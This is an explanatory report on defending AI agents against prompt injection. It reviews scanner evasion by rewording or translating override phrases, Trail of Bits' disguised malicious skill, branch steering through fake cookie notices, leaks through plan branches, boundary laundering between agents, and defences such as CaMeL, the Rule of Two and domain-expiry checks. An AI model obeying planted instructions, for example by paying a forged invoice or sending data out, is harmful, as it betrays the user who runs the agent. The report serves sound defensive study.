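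ClawHub asks its model to judge mainly whether a skill matches its stated purpose. CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* quotes the model's instructions: "You are not a malware classifier. You are an incoherence detector." According to those instructions, a "Benign" verdict doesn't mean a skill is safe, but a user who sees the verdict on a marketplace page may well assume it does.

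Most scanners also examine each skill separately. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that an agent may use several skills in one task and pass information between them. An attacker who controls a page the agent reads could cause the agent to combine two harmless skills and send out private data, without changing either skill.

#### Attackers who adapt

A classifier's detection rate measures its performance on a particular set of attacks, but real attackers can change their wording after seeing what gets caught. Adversa AI, a security company, tested eight skill scanners with plain and disguised versions of the same attacks. Five of them, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, caught a well-known phrase that tells a model to ignore its instructions, but missed the same request when the testers reworded it or translated it into Spanish. Two others had no detection for prompt injection.

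Language models can recognise a paraphrase, but attackers can get around them too. Trail of Bits wrote a skill that redirected a developer's package downloads to an attacker-controlled server. Comments in the code described this as a routine setting for a company's private network. Finding wording that got past the scanners took a few hours of trial and error. Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged the server's address and warned that someone might hijack it. It still rated the skill safe and did not raise the possibility that the server could already be malicious.

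The other three skills in the test took less than an hour in total to devise and build. Trail of Bits attributes this to the scanners being fixed targets, which attackers can practise on in private, as they can on a model. A company can make this harder by keeping its classifier secret and limiting the number of attempts, but attackers may be able to practise on a similar classifier.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). They adapted their attacks to each defence, using both automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, because they had tested against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones.

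A detection rate from a fixed test set is therefore best read as the rate for attackers who don't know about the classifier or don't adapt to it. Most attackers today probably fit this description, since nearly all the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were crude, though their method would have missed subtler ones.

### Why many alerts are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of the pages an agent opens are malicious, and a classifier flags 95% of those and 1% of harmless pages. Out of 10,000 pages, it flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 51% of its 194 alerts are wrong.

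In general, if p is the share of malicious pages, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / [pd + (1 − p)f].

The table shows how much the answer depends on each of the three. Faisal reports that 0.36% of results in AIR's WebSec Benchmark were malicious or risky, and Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on 0.0008% of archived web pages.

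| Malicious pages | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Malicious pages caught per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 10 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.36% | 95% | 1% | 34 | 100 | 74% |
| 0.0008% | 95% | 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 99.9% |

If attackers adapted and reduced the detection rate to 10%, as in the third row, the number of alerts would fall by less than half. A company that watched only that number might not realise that its classifier had stopped working.

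How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alert. If the agent skips the page and tries another search result, losing one harmless page in 100 does little harm. If the software stops the task and asks a person to decide, about half of the interruptions in the first row will be unnecessary, and people who see that many false alarms tend to start approving everything. A company could interrupt people only when the agent is about to do something risky after reading a flagged page.

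The detection rate can also overstate how much harm a classifier prevents, because agents may be most likely to obey the attacks it misses. Suppose that 95 of 100 malicious pages contain crude instructions, which agents follow 1% of the time, and the other five contain well-disguised ones, which agents follow 60% of the time. Without a classifier, agents would obey about four of the 100 pages on average, three of them disguised. A classifier that caught every crude page and none of the disguised ones would have a detection rate of 95%, but agents would obey only about a quarter fewer pages.

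## Limiting what a retrieved instruction can do, and closing the channel at its source

Some planted instructions will get past every address check and classifier, so a careful developer designs the agent assuming it will sometimes read one. The model may follow the instruction, but the software around it can limit the damage.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two language models, a design he called the dual LLM pattern. The privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools.

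*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of meeting notes sent to a colleague. The privileged model decides to fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the result. The quarantined model writes the summary. If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send email.

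Claude Code's fetch tool differs from the dual LLM pattern because its main model reads the summary. In that pattern, the privileged model can pass a summary to a tool but never reads it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes a gap in this pattern. If the plan is fixed in advance, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the agent will then use in carrying out the plan. In one example, the agent plans to write and send a reply. The injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in the reply, and the agent sends them without departing from its plan.

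### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, closes much of this gap by also tracking where each piece of data came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of the mechanism:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. The model finishes it before the agent reads any untrusted text.
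2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it, often as a specific type of value such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

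Suppose the program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address there, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. A message planted in the channel can't make the agent send a second email, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Because the address is tagged with its source, a policy can block emails to any address that came from the channel.

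Bob's real address would have the same tag, so a policy that blocks the attacker's address also blocks Bob's, unless the developer decides to trust the channel or the user confirms the recipient. CaMeL therefore needs someone to decide in advance which sources to trust for which arguments.

Tags can also miss information that leaks through which branch a program takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that takes one of two branches depending on the quarantined model's answer. An injection makes the answer 1 exactly when the private notes are 1. No private value appears in any tool call, but the branch taken reveals what the notes contain. A branch with k outcomes that an outsider can tell apart reveals up to log<sub>2</sub> k bits. Eight yes-or-no branches could reveal one character of a password, much as Paul's directory spelled out a name.

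### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with its designers' own code and policies. They combined 57 user tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel with 21 attacker goals, for 389 attack cases. Another model rewrote each injection over six rounds, given only the success rates of earlier versions.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
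|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 16.5% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, and the few that succeeded were all in the travel tasks. But each agent completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL, and the one using DeepSeek completed less than half as many as it did without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL prevented about one attack in 80 and lowered the task completion rate by 30 percentage points. That is a poor trade unless a successful attack would do serious harm, or real attackers are much better than the ones tested.

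CaMeL did even worse on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. According to Ma and colleagues, the benchmark's developers found that agents with CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. The attack success rate was also zero, but an agent that does nothing would get the same result. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on this benchmark because it needs detailed policies for each set of tasks, so difficulty in setting it up may explain part of the failure.

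*ROPE* (2026) proposes a lighter defence that doesn't require a fixed plan. It tracks the origin of each sensitive argument and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini with ROPE completed 59.6% of its tasks, and 4.4% of attacks succeeded. Ma and three of the co-authors also designed ROPE, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

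One of their attacks shows the limits of checking where data comes from. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the attacker had rewritten the bill as an ordinary invoice with a different account number. A classifier found nothing suspicious, and the agent paid. A strict rule on origins would have refused the payment because the account number came from the file, but it would also have refused an honest bill for the same reason.

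### Improvements and objections in 2026

*Learning to Inject* (2026) objects that CaMeL and similar designs give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote it, also helped design CaMeL. Many tasks do seem to need a plan that changes as the agent learns more.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to meet this objection for agents that look at a screen and click. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes a program with branches for every situation it expects, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans in an earlier benchmark.

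They report that this retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts per task. On 109 tasks, apparently those the unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 (28%) on the first. The loss is therefore much larger for a user who needs the agent to succeed the first time.

Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering. A program usually contains a step that closes cookie notices. The attacker puts a fake notice in an advertisement, the quarantined model reports the notice's position, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. The click was in the plan, so separating the two models did not prevent it. Cross-checks against the page's code and with a second model also failed to stop the attacks reliably. On a lapsed domain, the attacker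 controls the whole page instead of one advertisement, which should make steering easier.

#### When agents give work to other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another weakness in systems where one agent calls others. They gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A planted entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside email address.

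The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into a sentence to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction in the summary and added an email to the plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering. In their fix, agents send each other instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

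The researchers ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the fix. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the successful attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though they caution that stronger attacks might have worked.

On a separate benchmark of 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. The fix lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. CaMeL may therefore reduce completion less with better planners, although 13 points is still a lot. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote this paper and the one on computer use, and works for AI Sequrity, so neither paper is an independent test.

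CaMeL applies a policy when the program reaches a tool call, by which time the agent may already have done a lot of work. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a map of its possible steps and checks every path before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of it and rewrites the program. A developer could use this to reject any plan that installs a package named by a web page, before the agent opens the page. The map simplifies loops, so the check will sometimes reject a safe plan.

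### The Rule of Two

A company can also limit what an agent has access to, without changing how it plans. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" says an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: (A) it processes untrusted input, (B) it can access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change state or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, Meta says a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but C also covers actions such as deleting files, which do damage without sending any data out.

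Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant searches the web and has access to its user's details, but asks for confirmation before it books anything. A research assistant browses freely in an isolated browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. An internal coding agent can change production systems, but reads only material from authors the company trusts.

The rule is easy to explain and needs no special interpreter, but many agents are useful because they have all three properties. Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another within a session, for example by browsing first and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The planted text would still be in its context, though, and could cause the agent to damage anything it was able to change.

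Starting a new session clears the context, but the user usually wants to keep what the agent learned. If the user or a script copies the first session's answer into the second session's request, any instruction planted in that answer is copied too. This is boundary laundering again, with the user or script acting as the coordinating agent.

### Sandboxes, permissions and confirmation

A sandbox limits which files and programs a command can reach. It works even when the model has been fooled, because the operating system or a virtual machine enforces it. But someone has to set it up, and some builds fail inside it because they need files or services on the real machine. The sandbox also can't protect anything that the developer puts inside it or later copies out.

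Limits on outgoing connections make data theft harder, but data can still leave through any permitted connection, as in the attack on Claude Cowork. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can put sensitive data into a plausible message. To a network filter, this looks like an ordinary email, but CaMeL could block it because of the tags on its contents.

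Narrow permissions reduce what a successful attack can achieve. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. A developer's usual access key might let its holder read every project, publish packages and delete servers, but an agent repairing one build needs access only to that build's project. Narrow permissions take more work to administer, because someone has to create a separate key for each kind of task. People also tend to grant broader access when a narrow key makes a task fail.

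Human confirmation is the most flexible control because a person can approve an unusual action that a fixed rule would block. However, it slows the agent down, and Meta acknowledges that a user may approve an action without reading the warning. Even a developer who reads the warning has little basis for a decision if it shows only a package name. It would be more useful if it also showed which page recommended the package, who published the package and when the package first appeared.

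Models can also be trained to ask for clarification before they act. *Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently did so in its experiments, and describes this as a promising defence. But Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sehwag and others which found that agents become much more vulnerable to injection when they are trying to resolve an unclear request. The two findings are compatible if the agents sought clarification from different sources. Asking the user gives a person the chance to stop the attack, while an agent that searches the web may find an answer planted by the attacker.

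### The coding agent at the hijacked page

The table applies each control separately to the example from the first section, in which the coding agent has opened the lapsed documentation site, which now recommends a stranger's package.

| Control | What happens after the agent fetches the page | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by a separate model | The summary may name the stranger's package as the fix | Anything the agent's commands can do |
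| Fixed plan without tags | The page can't add a step, but a planned step may install whatever package the page names | Run the package |
| Fixed plan with a rule on package names from the web | The interpreter refuses the installation | Give a wrong answer and leave the build broken |
| Rule of Two, with no private data or keys | The package installs and runs | Tamper with the project |
| Sandbox | The package runs inside the sandbox | Read or alter the project files there |
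| Limits on outgoing connections | The package installs from a permitted registry but can't contact the attacker's server | Send data through a permitted service |
| Narrow permissions | The package runs, but finds no keys for other systems | Steal or damage whatever the agent can reach |
| Confirmation | The developer sees the command first | Run the package, if the developer approves it |

Only the rule on package names and an alert developer keep the package from running. The rule would also block the library's real replacement, since the agent would have learned that name from the web too. When the rule blocks a package, it is probably most practical for the agent to ask the developer, who can compare the package with the library's official repository.

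The agent's job is to change the project, so its changes eventually leave the sandbox. If it adds the stranger's package to the project's dependencies, the developer and every colleague who downloads the project may later install that package on unprotected machines. A person or program should therefore review new dependencies before they leave the sandbox, even if the build succeeded.

The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much they left to outside content. With no defence, their rewritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 79% of cases where the user left the choice of action open, and in 32% where the user specified everything. The first group contained only four tasks, but two of the three task sets in AgentDyn showed the same pattern. A developer who asks an agent to "bring this old project up to date" is making an open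 request. Asking it only to find the library's new name and report back, without installing anything, leaves a planted command much less room to influence what the agent does, but the developer then has to do the next step.

Using several controls together helps because they fail in different ways. An agent could still run the stranger's package even if it works in a sandbox, has a key for only one project, and has its new dependencies reviewed. But the attacker would then have access only to that project's files, and only while the sandbox existed, which is a much smaller loss than every password on the developer's machine.

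### What domain owners can do

All these controls leave the hijacked page online, where other agents can still read it. The library's maintainers could have prevented the attack by renewing the domain, usually for a few dollars a year. An owner who misses the deadline can often still recover the name, but PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) puts the fee during the redemption period at $70 to $200 or more.

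The owner pays this cost, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who still follow old links. A company has some reason to keep paying, because it wants to protect its name, but volunteers who have abandoned a project have almost no reason to. The owner would also have to keep renewing indefinitely, because a link can remain in a document for decades. An owner who wants to give up a domain can reduce the danger by first moving the site, redirecting visitors to the new address for a year or two, and asking the sites that send the most visitors to change their links, although some old links will remain.

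People who publish links share the responsibility. A program can check every domain in a set of documents, as Pandex did with llms.txt files, and the publisher can delete or replace links to the dead ones. This takes little extra work for a company that already tests its documentation. The company has to check who holds each domain as well as whether the page loads, because a hijacked page still loads. Old forum posts and abandoned tutorials are harder to fix, since often nobody maintains them.

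### PyPI's check for expired account domains

The Python Package Index (PyPI) has shown that one organisation can check for expired domains on behalf of many people. As with the registry accounts described earlier, whoever buys the expired domain behind a PyPI account's email address can request a password reset and may gain control of the account's packages. TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks* describes a 2022 case in which someone bought the domain connected with the ctx package and used it to deliver malware.

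PyPI now requires two-factor authentication, so the danger is greatest for accounts with no activity since the start of 2024. Their packages may still have many users.

PyPI checked all its account domains in April 2025 and then began daily checks. It gets each domain's status from Fastly's Domainr service. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI stops treating addresses on it as verified and won't send them password resets. By August 2025 it had done this to more than 1,800 addresses, about 1,500 of them in the first round.

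When a domain follows the usual path to deletion, a stranger cannot acquire it until 35 days after PyPI's signal first appears. A daily check will almost certainly find the domain in time, and even a check every 30 days would.

The method may miss an expired domain that a registrar auctions, because the sale can skip the redemption period. PyPI says it won't detect transfers of domains that haven't expired, because it assumes both parties agreed. But the old owner may not know about an auction after expiry.

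The check also covers only the email addresses of account holders, not the links on a package's page, so agents can still follow a link to a documentation site whose domain has expired. PyPI could run the same status check on those links and hide or label the ones with expired domains, though it would have many more domains to check.

PyPI carries out most of this work with support from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, and Fastly has also helped. Account holders and everyone who installs their packages benefit. A smaller drawback is that legitimate owners who let a domain lapse have more trouble recovering their accounts, so PyPI advises people who use their own domain to add a second address with a well-known email provider.

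### Search providers, registries and package indexes

Search providers are better placed than most to protect agents because they decide which addresses an agent receives. They could run a check like PyPI's on the domains in their results. A domain in its redemption period has no working site, so searchers would lose almost nothing if the provider dropped it then. Doing so would have removed many of AIR's 36 free domains from search results before anyone could buy them. If a domain later reappeared with a new creation date, the provider could treat it as a new site and not restore its old ranking.

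The second step would be more effective against attackers, since it removes the ranking they are paying for. It would also penalise an owner who lost a domain by accident and bought it back, so providers would need a way to restore that owner's ranking. And it would miss domains sold at auction, for the same reason that PyPI's check does.

The provider would pay for the checks and handle the complaints, while agents' users would benefit. A search company that sells results to agent developers has a commercial reason to run the checks if customers compare providers on safety, as AIR's benchmark encourages them to. It has less reason if nobody can trace a compromised machine back to a search result. Developers could require in their contracts that the provider remove lapsed domains within a fixed number of days.

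Package indexes and hosting companies can also stop strangers from reusing names. After watchTowr's study, Amazon made the abandoned buckets' names unavailable. An index could reserve a deleted package's name, or an unregistered name that installation tools request unusually often. That would have helped in Clerk's case. Reserving names would keep honest developers from using some good ones, so the index would need a process for releasing them.

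Registries have the most complete information because they know when each domain was deleted and registered again. They could give search providers and package indexes a reliable feed of these changes, which would take less work than having each of them query millions of domains. The feed would cover auctions of expired domains only if registrars reported them. Registrars have little incentive to do so, because a warning that a domain had recently changed hands would lower its price. ICANN could require the reports for generic endings such as .com, but country-code registries would have to adopt the practice themselves.
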